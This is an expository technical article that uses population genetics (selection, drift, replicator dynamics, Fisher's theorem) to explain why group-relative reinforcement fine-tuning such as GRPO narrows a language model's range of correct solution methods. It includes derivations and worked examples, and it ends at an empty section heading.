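# How selection and drift narrow a model's behaviour in group-relative reinforcement fine-tuning

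## Group-relative training and the terms of population genetics

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage of training a large language model. After the model has learned to predict text, it generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In group-relative training, the model answers each problem several times, and each answer's score matters only relative to the scores of the other answers to that problem. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *ReAPO* (2026), a paper on exploration in such training, calls the most popular approach to learning from automatically checkable rewards.

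Models trained in this way solve more problems at the first attempt, but often in fewer ways than before. Researchers call this diversity collapse. Since 2025, some have tried to explain it with population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread and disappear. They treat the different kinds of answer to a problem as competing types that share a fixed total of probability. A kind of answer gains probability when it earns a higher reward than average. It can also gain or lose probability by chance, because each update uses only a handful of samples.

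### One training step

A step starts from a prompt, say a competition problem in mathematics. The model samples G complete answers to it. Each answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts together are the group. The model picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts usually differ. A verifier, which is an automatic checker that compares final answers or runs tests on code, marks each rollout 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The trainer then computes an advantage for each rollout i from its reward rᵢ:

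Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Last comes the update. Write π(yᵢ | x) for the model's probability of producing rollout yᵢ given prompt x, θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate. The basic change in the parameters is

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) makes rollout yᵢ more likely. The update moves them in this direction if the rollout's advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage.

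Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If seven of the eight are right, each correct rollout gets only +0.38, and the single wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group causes no update.

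Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a compact form of this rule. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt is the average gradient of the right rollouts minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That multiplier is 0.433 in the example, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group splits evenly, and falls to zero in a silent group. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be silent. Two popular variants of GRPO change this part of the procedure. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, while DAPO samples more groups than it needs and discards the silent ones.

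Full GRPO adds two restraints, clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value when the model sampled the rollout. The KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training.

### From DeepSeekMath to current reasoning models

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), largely to save memory and computation. Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard method at the time, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. With 64 rollouts per question, it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH benchmark. The rewards came from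 a trained reward model rather than a verifier.

Right-or-wrong rewards became prominent a year later, when *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model with rule-based checks of the final answer and its format. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

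GRPO is still in use, though not always at the same stage of training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trains separate specialist models with GRPO, then trains one final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. That second stage replaced an earlier round of mixed reinforcement learning. Group sizes have stayed small, and Bay and Yearick give 8 or 16 as the usual choice.

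### The biological terms

Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) and Sewall Wright's "Evolution in Mendelian Populations" (1931) are founding works of population genetics. The Wright–Fisher model, the field's standard model of a finite population, is named after both men.

In a culture of 100 yeast cells, each cell has a single copy of a certain gene. Biologists call such cells haploid and the alternative forms of a gene its alleles. Ninety cells carry allele A and ten carry allele B, so B has a frequency of 10 percent. In the Wright–Fisher model, the next generation also has 100 cells, and each new cell's parent is drawn at random from the current generation. If the two alleles don't affect reproduction, the expected number of B cells is still ten. The actual number varies with a standard deviation of three, so seven or thirteen would not be unusual. This random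 change is called genetic drift. The term can be confusing because mathematicians use "drift" for the systematic part of a random motion, and *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) remarks that geneticists should have said "diffusion".

If each B cell is 10 percent more likely than each A cell to become a parent, B's expected frequency in the next generation is 11/101, or 10.9 percent. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that a carrier leaves, and selection is the systematic change in allele frequencies caused by differences in fitness. A copying error that creates a third allele is a mutation. Fixation occurs when one allele reaches 100 percent, and without mutation the lost alleles cannot return.

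Selection and drift act together, so the fitter allele does not always win. Motoo Kimura derived a formula for its chances, which *Phase transitions in microbial lineage trees* (2026) gives for a population in which one random cell disappears whenever another divides. With N cells, a fitness advantage s and a starting frequency f, the probability of fixation is approximately

(1 − e^(−Nsf)) / (1 − e^(−Ns))

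For the ten B cells among 100, this gives B a 21 percent chance of taking over if it has a 2 percent advantage. With no advantage the chance is 10 percent, which is B's starting frequency. With a 2 percent disadvantage it is still about 3.5 percent, so a harmful allele occasionally takes over. Kimura went on to argue in 1968 that much of molecular evolution is drift among alleles of equal fitness.

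Selection by itself does not preserve variety in haploids either. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, studied a standard model of two interacting genes under weak selection. They proved that, from almost every starting point, each gene ends with a single allele, as long as the fitness values are distinct. Preserving several alleles requires another process, such as mutation. Their proof relied on the fact that allele frequencies in this model change according to a form of multiplicative weights, a long-established algorithm in machine learning. This equivalence makes the comparison between genes and language models more plausible.

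### From token sequences to variants

A language model has no obvious equivalent of alleles, because a single prompt allows an enormous number of token sequences, most pairs of which differ only in wording. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that assigns every possible sequence to one of a small number of "reasoning modes". Each mode is a variant, a kind of answer treated as one competing type. Its share is the sum of the model's probabilities for all the sequences assigned to it.

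The result then depends on the function. Suppose a model is asked what a shirt cost before a 20 percent discount brought it to $40, and it produces eight rollouts. Three divide 40 by 0.8 in a line of prose. Two write the equation 0.8x = 40 and solve it. One calculates that a tenth of the original price is 40/8, or $5, and multiplies by ten. The last two add 20 percent to 40 and get $48, which is wrong.

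- Grouping by exact text gives eight variants with one rollout each.
- Grouping by final answer gives two variants, $50 with six rollouts and $48 with two.
- Grouping by arithmetic operations gives three. The equation and the line of prose both come down to dividing 40 by 0.8, so that variant has five rollouts.
- Grouping by embedding, meaning by the closeness of numerical vectors that a separate model computes from the texts, might give four variants by separating the algebra from the prose. A looser threshold would merge them again.

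If training now drives the model to divide by 0.8 every time, it has lost a method under the operations rule but only a mistake under the final-answer rule. On any problem with a single correct answer, grouping by final answer puts all correct rollouts into one variant, so it cannot reveal a collapse among correct methods. Grouping by exact text makes nearly every rollout its own variant, so the counts reveal almost nothing about shares. Studies of lost methods therefore need a rule between these two extremes. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), for example, tracks the probability of semantically distinct correct solutions.

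Rad and colleagues say their results do not depend on which reasonable grouping one chooses. This seems right for the direction in which the total share of correct answers moves, but it is harder to accept for the speed. In their equations, the speed depends on the sum of the squared shares, and merging two variants changes that sum. Their model also requires each variant to be wholly right or wholly wrong, but a variant defined by its method will usually contain some rollouts with arithmetic errors, so its fitness is an average reward between 0 and 1.

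### The correspondence and its loose points

| Population genetics | Group-relative training |
|---|---|
| Allele | Variant: a kind of answer to one prompt |
| Frequency of an allele | Share: the model's probability of producing the variant |
| Fitness | The variant's expected reward, which the trainer converts into an advantage |
| Selection | Systematic change in shares caused by differences in reward |
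| Genetic drift | Random change in shares caused by sampling a finite group |
| Fixation | One variant holding practically all the probability |
| Mutation | No direct counterpart |

The entry for drift omits the largest difference. In the Wright–Fisher model, the sample becomes the next generation, so an allele missing from the sample is lost. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that training models on text generated by their predecessors is exactly Wright–Fisher drift in the simplest case, where the models learn only single-word statistics and the new text completely replaces the old. In GRPO, the "population" is instead a probability distribution stored in the model's parameters, and the rollouts are only samples from it. A variant with a share of 1 percent is missing from 92 percent of groups of eight, but the model can still produce it in the next round, because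 its share changes only as much as the parameter update changes it.

A group of eight is not equivalent to a population of eight, because the learning rate also affects the amount of drift. Rad and colleagues estimate that the random fluctuation per step shrinks with the square root of the group size, G, and grows in proportion to the learning rate, so a lower learning rate makes the population behave as if it were larger. The yeast culture has no setting equivalent to the learning rate.

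Rollouts also lack parents and offspring. The trainer discards them after use, and any continuity is in the parameters. It is also an approximation to say that every step uses a fresh sample. The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used reinforcement learning alone, generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them across 16 updates, so the later updates used rollouts from a slightly older model.

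Fitness is relative to the rest of the group. The same correct answer received an advantage of +1.73 in a group with two correct rollouts and +0.38 in a group with seven. A wrong rollout does worse than fail to reproduce, since the update lowers its probability. The equations of motion describe how these advantages translate into growth, and the two candidates disagree about how much an already common variant benefits.

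As for mutation, Rad and colleagues point out that in their equations a variant with zero probability stays at zero, so training can reweight the solutions a model already has but cannot create new ones. A language model gives every token sequence some positive probability, so in practice "zero" means too rare to appear in a group of any practical size. Random sampling draws from the existing distribution and adds no new type to it, so it does not count as mutation.

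Finally, each prompt has its own variants and shares, like a separate population. But the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so an update made for one prompt also shifts the shares in others, sometimes making the model worse at problems it could previously solve.

### Measuring success and variety

Let r be the probability that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct. This is pass@1, the quantity behind the AIME figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is

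pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k

because all k samples fail with probability (1 − r)^k. A problem with r = 0.05 has a pass@8 of 34 percent and a pass@32 of 81 percent. For a benchmark, researchers compute the value problem by problem and then take the average. A high pass@k at large k therefore indicates that most problems are within the model's reach, even if it seldom solves some of them at the first try.

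Policy entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of outcomes, when all are equally likely. The outcomes may be possible next tokens, whole answers or variants. For next tokens, one averages the entropy over the positions in an answer. For whole answers, entropy accumulates over the steps of the reasoning, as *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) notes. These entropies may not fall equally. For example, a model can keep varying its phrasing long after it has settled on a single method.

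Neither pass@k nor entropy shows how many correct methods a model has. For example, one model might solve a problem by five different methods, each with probability 10 percent, and make the same mistake the other half of the time. Another might have one correct method, with probability 50 percent, and five different mistakes at 10 percent each. Both have r = 0.5, so they have the same pass@k for every k, and both have an entropy over variants of 1.50 with natural logarithms. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, criticise the usual entropy measures because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, so high entropy may only reflect a wide range of errors. They propose an "effective entropy" that keeps only the terms for correct answers, which in this example is 1.15 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. This measure depends on how often the model is right as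 well as on variety, so a model with a single correct method can raise its score by increasing that method's probability from 10 to 30 percent. To compare variety directly, Fu and colleagues counted the distinct strategies among equal numbers of correct answers.

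## Selection: how rewards change the share of a behaviour

A variant with an above-average reward usually gains share, but the rate depends on how the trainer turns advantages into changes in the model. Two ways of doing this lead to different laws of selection, which both follow from a simplified setting with one prompt, a fixed list of variants and a separately adjustable score for each variant.

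### Two laws from one softmax

Let zᵢ be the score of variant i. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that are positive and add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the scores change over training time t, the shares change at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (dzᵢ/dt − Σⱼ pⱼ dzⱼ/dt)

A variant gains share when its score rises faster than the share-weighted average rate across all variants. In matrix notation, dp/dt = J(p) dz/dt, where p is the vector of shares, z is the vector of scores, and J(p) = Diag(p) − ppᵀ. Diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with the shares on its diagonal.

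Suppose each score rises in proportion to the variant's advantage, so that dzᵢ/dt = ηAᵢ. With Ā = Σ pⱼAⱼ for the average advantage, the result is the replicator law:

dpᵢ/dt = η pᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā), or dp/dt = η J(p) A

Biologists use the same equation to describe selection in a large haploid population. *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information* (Karev, 2009) derives it by letting each type multiply at its own rate and tracking each type's share of the population.

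A trainer can obtain the replicator law with either the natural gradient or a KL-proximal step. The natural gradient measures the length of a step by the change in probabilities rather than in scores. The KL-proximal step sets the new shares q to maximise Σ qᵢAᵢ − (1/η) KL(q‖p), where the KL term penalises moving away from the current shares p. The solution makes qᵢ proportional to pᵢ exp(ηAᵢ), which is the multiplicative-weights rule that Mehta and colleagues found in genetics. For small η, this rule reduces to the replicator law.

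Plain gradient ascent gives something else. The derivative of the expected advantage Σ pⱼAⱼ with respect to zᵢ, holding the advantages fixed, is pᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā). The scores therefore change as dz/dt = η J(p) A, and the softmax applies J(p) a second time. This is the logit-gradient law ("logit" is another word for a score behind a softmax):

dp/dt = η J(p)² A, or dpᵢ/dt = η pᵢ [pᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā) − Σⱼ pⱼ²(Aⱼ − Ā)]

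A variant's share now affects its growth twice. A variant with a share of 10 percent supplies only a tenth of the rollouts, so its advantage changes its score by only a tenth as much as it otherwise would. The softmax then converts any rise in the score into a rise in probability that is again roughly proportional to the share. The natural gradient cancels only the first of these factors.

For example, suppose two correct variants have shares of 40 and 10 percent and a wrong one has the remaining 50 percent. GRPO then assigns them advantages of +1, +1 and −1, respectively. Under the replicator law, both correct variants initially grow at the same relative rate, η. Under the logit-gradient law, the common one initially grows at 0.48η and the rare one at 0.18η, so the common variant gains share relative to the rare one even though both are correct.

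Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) identified the extra factor in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* while studying learning in games. They showed its effect in matching pennies, where the learner wins by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. A learner using a plain softmax gradient learned to play heads, then switched slowly because tails had become improbable. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, this learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while with multiplicative weights the shortfall stayed constant.

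Their remedy changes one line of the algorithm and skips the gradient through the softmax. But when only sampled actions are available, an unbiased estimate must divide by the probability of the sampled action, so the update for a variant with a share of 1 percent is multiplied by 100 whenever that variant is sampled. The plain gradient also multiplies by the share, which cancels the division. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the replicator-style update therefore has higher variance.

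Rad and colleagues assign the logit-gradient law to GRPO, because its basic update is a plain gradient step, and the replicator law to "GRPO with KL regularization". The second label is easy to misread because the KL term in their derivation measures distance from the current model, whereas the usual GRPO penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model and pulls the shares back towards it.

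Both laws are smooth equations, but training moves in steps. In biology, random fluctuations average out as the population becomes large. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the corresponding limit here is a small learning rate, citing a theorem that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 for a simple learning rule. The equations still apply when groups are small, as long as each step is small enough for the fluctuations to average out over many groups.

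### Right against wrong answers

Accuracy depends only on the total share of wrong answers, p, and the success rate is r = 1 − p. If the verifier is perfect and the groups are large enough for their statistics to match the true probabilities, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(p(1−p)). A right answer has an advantage of p/σ and a wrong one has −(1−p)/σ, so the gap between them is 1/σ.

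If there is one right and one wrong variant, a single adjustable score is enough, namely the logarithm of the odds of being wrong. The plain gradient moves this score at the rate −η p(1−p)/σ, which equals −η√(p(1−p)). The softmax multiplies the rate by p(1−p), giving the equation of Rad and colleagues:

dp/dt = −η [p(1−p)]^(3/2)

Learning is fastest when half the answers are right, because p(1−p) peaks there. The speed is 0.125η at a success rate of 50 percent but only about 0.001η at 1 percent. Learning starts slowly because few rollouts contain a correct answer to reinforce, and because a rare answer gains little probability from a given rise in its score. In the exact solution, the success rate takes 14.4/η to climb from 1 to 10 percent, but 10.7/η to climb from 10 to 90 percent. Rad and colleagues relate the peak in speed to experiments by Bae and others (2025), who found that problems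 with a success rate near 50 percent were the most learnable.

Learning is also slow at the end. When p is small, the equation becomes dp/dt = −η p^(3/2), with the approximate solution p = 4/(ηt)². Doubling the training time therefore cuts the remaining errors to a quarter. Under exponential decay, each equal stretch of training would instead remove the same fraction of the remaining errors.

With several variants on each side, the equation for the total wrong share has one more factor:

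dp/dt = −η [p(1−p)]^(3/2) (C₊ + C₋)

C₊ is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers belong to the same variant, and C₋ is the same quantity for wrong answers. Each is 1 with a single variant and 1/n with n equally common variants. A model with five equally common methods and five equally common mistakes would therefore learn at a fifth of the speed of a model with one of each. With one correct variant and one wrong one, the factor is 2 instead of 1 because each variant now has its own score, but a change of learning rate cancels the difference.

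The replicator law gives dp/dt = −η√(p(1−p)) however many variants there are, because merging two variants with the same advantage leaves the equation unchanged. Merging them does change the logit-gradient law, so that law can hold for at most one way of dividing answers into variants, and the speeds it predicts depend on which division is used.

### The size of one update

Large groups are an idealisation. The identity of Bay and Yearick is exact for a single group of any size. Suppose k of the G rollouts are right. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

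σ = √(k(G−k)) / G

Each right rollout has an advantage of (G−k)/(Gσ) and each wrong one −k/(Gσ). Let s₊ be the average of the gradients ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) over the right rollouts and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. There are k terms of the first kind and G−k of the second, so the update before multiplication by the learning rate is

(1/G) · [k · (G−k)/(Gσ) · s₊ − (G−k) · k/(Gσ) · s₋] = [k(G−k)/(G²σ)] · (s₊ − s₋)

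Because k(G−k)/G² is σ², the fraction simplifies to σ, and the update is σ(s₊ − s₋).

The length of the update is σ multiplied by the length of s₊ − s₋, although Bay and Yearick describe it as σ alone. The two agree in the model with a single score, where the contrast between right and wrong is always 1, but in a language model the contrast varies from prompt to prompt. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) had already given the same formula, crediting it to earlier work, and showed that, for large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√r) instead of the success rate r. Bay and Yearick add a calculation of what follows for groups of realistic size.

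With a success rate of r, and therefore a wrong share of p = 1 − r, a group is silent (all right or all wrong) with probability

p^G + (1−p)^G

A group of eight has a 0.8 percent chance of being silent when the success rate is 50 percent, a 66 percent chance when it is 5 percent and a 92 percent chance when it is 1 percent. Bay and Yearick got the 44 percent mentioned earlier by averaging this probability over the Big-Math collection, using the recorded success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, which had attempted each problem 64 times. When they drew groups of eight from those attempts, 43 percent were silent.

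Larger groups reduce the silent rate only gradually. On Big-Math, the calculated rate falls from 32 percent for groups of 16 to 17 percent for groups of 64. Bay and Yearick call 11.2 percent of the problems silent at every group size, because Llama solved them either never or always. This claim is too strong for the problems Llama never solved, because a model with a true success rate of 1 percent fails 64 times in a row more than half the time, and a large enough group would eventually contain a success.

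Silent groups also weaken the average update on hard problems. In the single-score model, a problem with a 5 percent success rate would receive an average update of √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218, from very large groups. Groups of eight give 0.117, which is 54 percent of that. Reaching 95 percent of the large-group value takes 69 rollouts per group, compared with 11 for a problem with a 50 percent success rate.

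Group size also changes the tail of the learning curve. Once the wrong share p is far below 1/G, a fraction of about Gp of the groups contain a wrong answer, nearly always just one. The multiplier in such a group is √(G−1)/G, so the average update is about p√(G−1) instead of √p. Substituting this into the logit-gradient law gives dp/dt ≈ −η√(G−1) p², so the wrong share falls as 1/t. The 1/t² tail therefore holds only for large groups. With eight rollouts per group, it changes to 1/t once p is well below 1/8.

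### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO to remove two biases from GRPO. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. It also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the second division, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and the update becomes σ²(s₊ − s₋).

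The second bias, which comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, shifts weight towards nearly decided prompts relative to Dr. GRPO, but GRPO still gives contested prompts larger updates if the right–wrong contrasts are alike. Under GRPO, the multiplier for a whole group of eight is 0.33 when one answer is wrong and 0.5 when the group is evenly split. Under Dr. GRPO, the multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages in nearly decided groups and puts most emphasis on those prompts. This is true of single rollouts but can mislead about whole groups. A wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO when it is the only one in a group of eight, and −1 when the group is evenly split.

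With very large groups, Big-Math problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent would receive 13.9 percent of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 percent under GRPO. The difference is much smaller with groups of eight. Bay and Yearick measured 14.3 percent under Dr. GRPO and 17.0 percent under GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single score. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 88 percent under Dr. GRPO and 99 percent under GRPO. The simulation is a good check on the algebra, but its prompts shared no parameters, so it cannot show what happens in a language model.

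The experiments with real models do not answer the question either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Dr. GRPO kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from growing longer and longer while preserving accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, and the benefit was in length, so this result is mainly evidence about the length bias.

DAPO keeps the standard deviation and uses dynamic sampling, which replaces silent groups with newly sampled ones until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) explains that as the model masters more prompts, fewer groups in each batch contribute to the update, which becomes noisier. In a series of runs that added one technique at a time to GRPO, dynamic sampling came last and raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 42 to 50 percent. This was the largest gain in the series, although the order of the additions may have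 affected it.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for directing training towards problems of medium difficulty. In groups of eight, a problem with a success rate of 5 percent passes the filter 34 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a problem with a success rate of 50 percent. But a group whose answers all receive the same reward contributes nothing under ordinary GRPO either. If the trainer draws replacement prompts at random from the same collection, filtering leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The update is only larger, because the total is divided by the number of useful groups instead of the number of all groups. When 44 percent of groups have identical rewards, the step grows by a factor of about 1.8. The neglect of hard problems in DAPO is therefore already present in GRPO. If the trainer instead sampled the same hard prompt again until it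 produced a group with mixed rewards, such prompts would get more weight.

The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes training a model for school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of eight held back further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a prompt, leaving only wrong ones to compare. DAPO's published rule cannot do this because it discards whole groups, so either the implementation differed or something else held back improvement.

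### Local competition and Fisher's theorem

Each group has its own mean and standard deviation, so a rollout competes only with answers to the same prompt. A correct answer therefore earns a larger advantage on a hard problem than on an easy one, just as a fish that competes only within its own pond leaves more offspring among slow neighbours than among fast ones. Biologists call this kind of local competition soft selection. Under soft selection, however, each pond contributes a fixed number of offspring to the next generation, whereas a prompt's contribution under GRPO grows with its standard deviation and is zero when all its rollouts score the same.

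Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection describes a similar dependence on variation. In its simplest form, for haploids with fixed fitness values, selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Karev uses a more general equation, in which the population average of any fixed trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance of that trait with fitness. When the trait is fitness itself, this covariance is the variance in fitness.

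Now let reward be the trait. Without division by σ, a variant's fitness is its reward, and the replicator law raises the success rate at the speed ησ², exactly as Fisher's theorem states. Dividing the advantages by σ reduces one power of the standard deviation and makes the speed ησ. The logit-gradient law multiplies either result by a further σ². For one right and one wrong variant with a single score, and for large groups, the combinations are:

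| Law and advantage | Growth of success rate | Speed at 5% success, relative to 50% | Decline of a small wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, divided by σ (GRPO) | ησ | 44% | Reaches zero in finite time |
| Replicator, undivided (Dr. GRPO) | ησ² | 19% | Exponential |
| Logit-gradient, divided by σ (GRPO) | ησ³ | 8% | 1/t² |
| Logit-gradient, undivided (Dr. GRPO) | ησ⁴ | 4% | 1/t |

Fisher's theorem holds exactly only in the second row. Under all four combinations, learning should be fastest at 50 percent success and stop when answers no longer differ in reward. Observing the fastest learning at 50 percent therefore cannot show which law applies. Measurements at low success rates would be more informative, because the four predictions differ there by a factor of up to twelve.

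### Where the idealisation breaks down

The equations assume that clipping has no effect. Rad and colleagues show that this is accurate to first order if each step is much smaller than the clipping thresholds. Clipping is also inactive in the first update after sampling, because the model has not yet changed. The main *DAPO* run, however, made 16 updates for each batch of rollouts, so clipping could suppress part of the gradient in the later updates. Its thresholds were 20 percent for decreases in a token's probability and 28 percent for increases, with the higher threshold for increases meant to counter entropy collapse.

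Large steps also require different mathematics. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the opposite extreme, in which the trainer finds the best possible model for the current advantages before sampling again, subject to a KL penalty of strength β towards the reference model. If r is the current success rate, the new odds of success are

(odds of the reference model) × exp(1 / (β√(r(1−r) + ε)))

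where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proved that this recursion has fixed points with a success rate above that of the reference model. So the penalty preserves some wrong answers, whereas the unpenalised equations eliminate them. But the assumption of complete optimisation is severe. With β = 0.1, a problem at 50 percent would rise almost to 100 percent after a single round. The derivation also leaves out clipping and assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, for every prompt independently.

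Real models cannot adjust the score of each variant independently, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. By the chain rule, a plain gradient step changes the scores as dz/dt = η K J(p) A, where Kᵢⱼ measures how much a parameter change that raises the score of variant j also raises that of variant i. The logit-gradient law assumes that K is the identity matrix, so changing one variant's score leaves the others unchanged. In a real model, rewarding one algebraic solution probably also raises the scores of similar solutions, including wrong ones, and of solutions to other prompts. The speeds also depend on the optimiser. The DAPO run used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A uniformly smaller gradient therefore need not produce a smaller step, and σ mainly affects how much weight each prompt has within a batch.

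Selection among whole behaviours can still occur in a network with shared parameters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) first trained a model to imitate a mixture of 20 behaviours. Science questions were labelled A to F, and each behaviour answered the questions under three of these labels and refused the rest. Reinforcement learning then used only questions labelled A, D and F, with a reward for correct answers. One behaviour answered all three of these labels, and no other answered more than two. Its probability rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on the trained labels rose to about 60 percent, while accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero, although those questions required the same knowledge. Both laws predict this result because that behaviour had the highest expected reward, but their predictions differ when several behaviours earn the same reward.

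## Competition between equally correct solutions

Under both laws, correct variants grow at the expense of wrong ones, but the laws differ for correct variants that earn the same reward. Under the replicator law, these variants grow at the same relative rate, so the ratios between them never change. Under the logit-gradient law, the most common one grows fastest and eventually displaces the others.

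### Why the most common method wins

Let yᵢ be variant i's share of the correct answers, so that yᵢ = pᵢ/(1−p), where p is again the total share of wrong answers. Under the logit-gradient law, the score of variant i changes at the rate ηpᵢ(Aᵢ − Ā). The average advantage is zero and every correct variant has the advantage p/σ, so with σ = √(p(1−p)) the rate is κ(p)yᵢ, where κ(p) = η√(p(1−p)). Passing these rates through the softmax gives

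dyᵢ/dt = κ(p) yᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

The sum Σⱼ yⱼ² is C₊, the probability that two random correct answers belong to the same variant. A variant's share of the correct answers grows if it is above C₊ and shrinks if it is below. *G2RPO* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation and proves that the ranking of the variants never changes and that C₊ never falls. In the limit, the variant that was most common at the start therefore accounts for all the correct answers. An exact tie for first place would last forever in the smooth equation, but chance breaks it in real training.

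Biologists call this positive frequency dependence, meaning that a type does better the more common it is. The warning colours of poisonous butterflies are a standard example, because predators learn to avoid the pattern they meet most often. In fine-tuning, the verifier scores all correct methods the same, so the advantage comes from the learning rule rather than the environment. The rule gives more updates to methods that appear in more rollouts.

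Wrong variants even out for the same reason. If wₘ is a variant's share of the wrong answers, its score falls at the rate κ(p)wₘ, so

dwₘ/dt = −κ(p) wₘ (wₘ − Σⱼ wⱼ²)

A mistake that makes up 40 percent of the wrong answers loses score four times as fast as one that makes up 10 percent. This negative frequency dependence pushes the surviving mistakes towards equal shares while their total shrinks.

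### A worked example

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Three methods supply 50, 30 and 20 percent of its correct answers, and ten equally common mistakes supply the wrong ones. Rad and colleagues give a closed-form solution for yᵢ, method i's share of the correct answers. If this share starts at qᵢ, then at any later time it is proportional to qᵢ/(1 − Iqᵢ), where I rises from 0 towards 1/0.5 = 2 as training proceeds.

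Integrating the equation for accuracy along the same path gives the odds of a correct answer, which start at 1:

odds = M · exp(0.1τ), with M = Σ qᵢ/(1 − Iqᵢ) and τ = −Σ log(1 − Iqᵢ)

The 0.1 is the probability that two random wrong answers contain the same mistake. At I = 1.939, M is 17.4 and τ is 4.85, so the odds are about 28 to 1.

| Accuracy | Split of correct answers, logit-gradient law | Split, replicator law |
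|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 75% | 68 / 21 / 11 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 90% | 85 / 10 / 5 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 97% | 94 / 4 / 2 | 50 / 30 / 20 |

The second method also loses probability in absolute terms. Although it is always correct, its share of all answers rises from 15 percent to about 17 percent and then falls to 4 percent. Its score keeps rising, but the leading method's score rises faster, and softmax probabilities must sum to 1.

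The amount of narrowing also depends on the mistakes. If the model made one kind of mistake instead of ten, the leading method would make up only about 70 percent of correct answers at the same final accuracy. This is because a single common mistake disappears quickly, and the correct methods compete only while there are wrong answers to contrast them with. If the model had started at 10 percent accuracy with ten kinds of mistake, the leading method would end with more than 99 percent of correct answers. The logit-gradient law therefore predicts the most narrowing on problems that have many different wrong answers and that the model rarely solves at first but eventually learns to solve.

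Dr. GRPO should produce the same table. Leaving out the division by σ changes κ(p) from ησ to ησ², which slows the competition and the rise in accuracy by the same factor.

### The same bias in small groups

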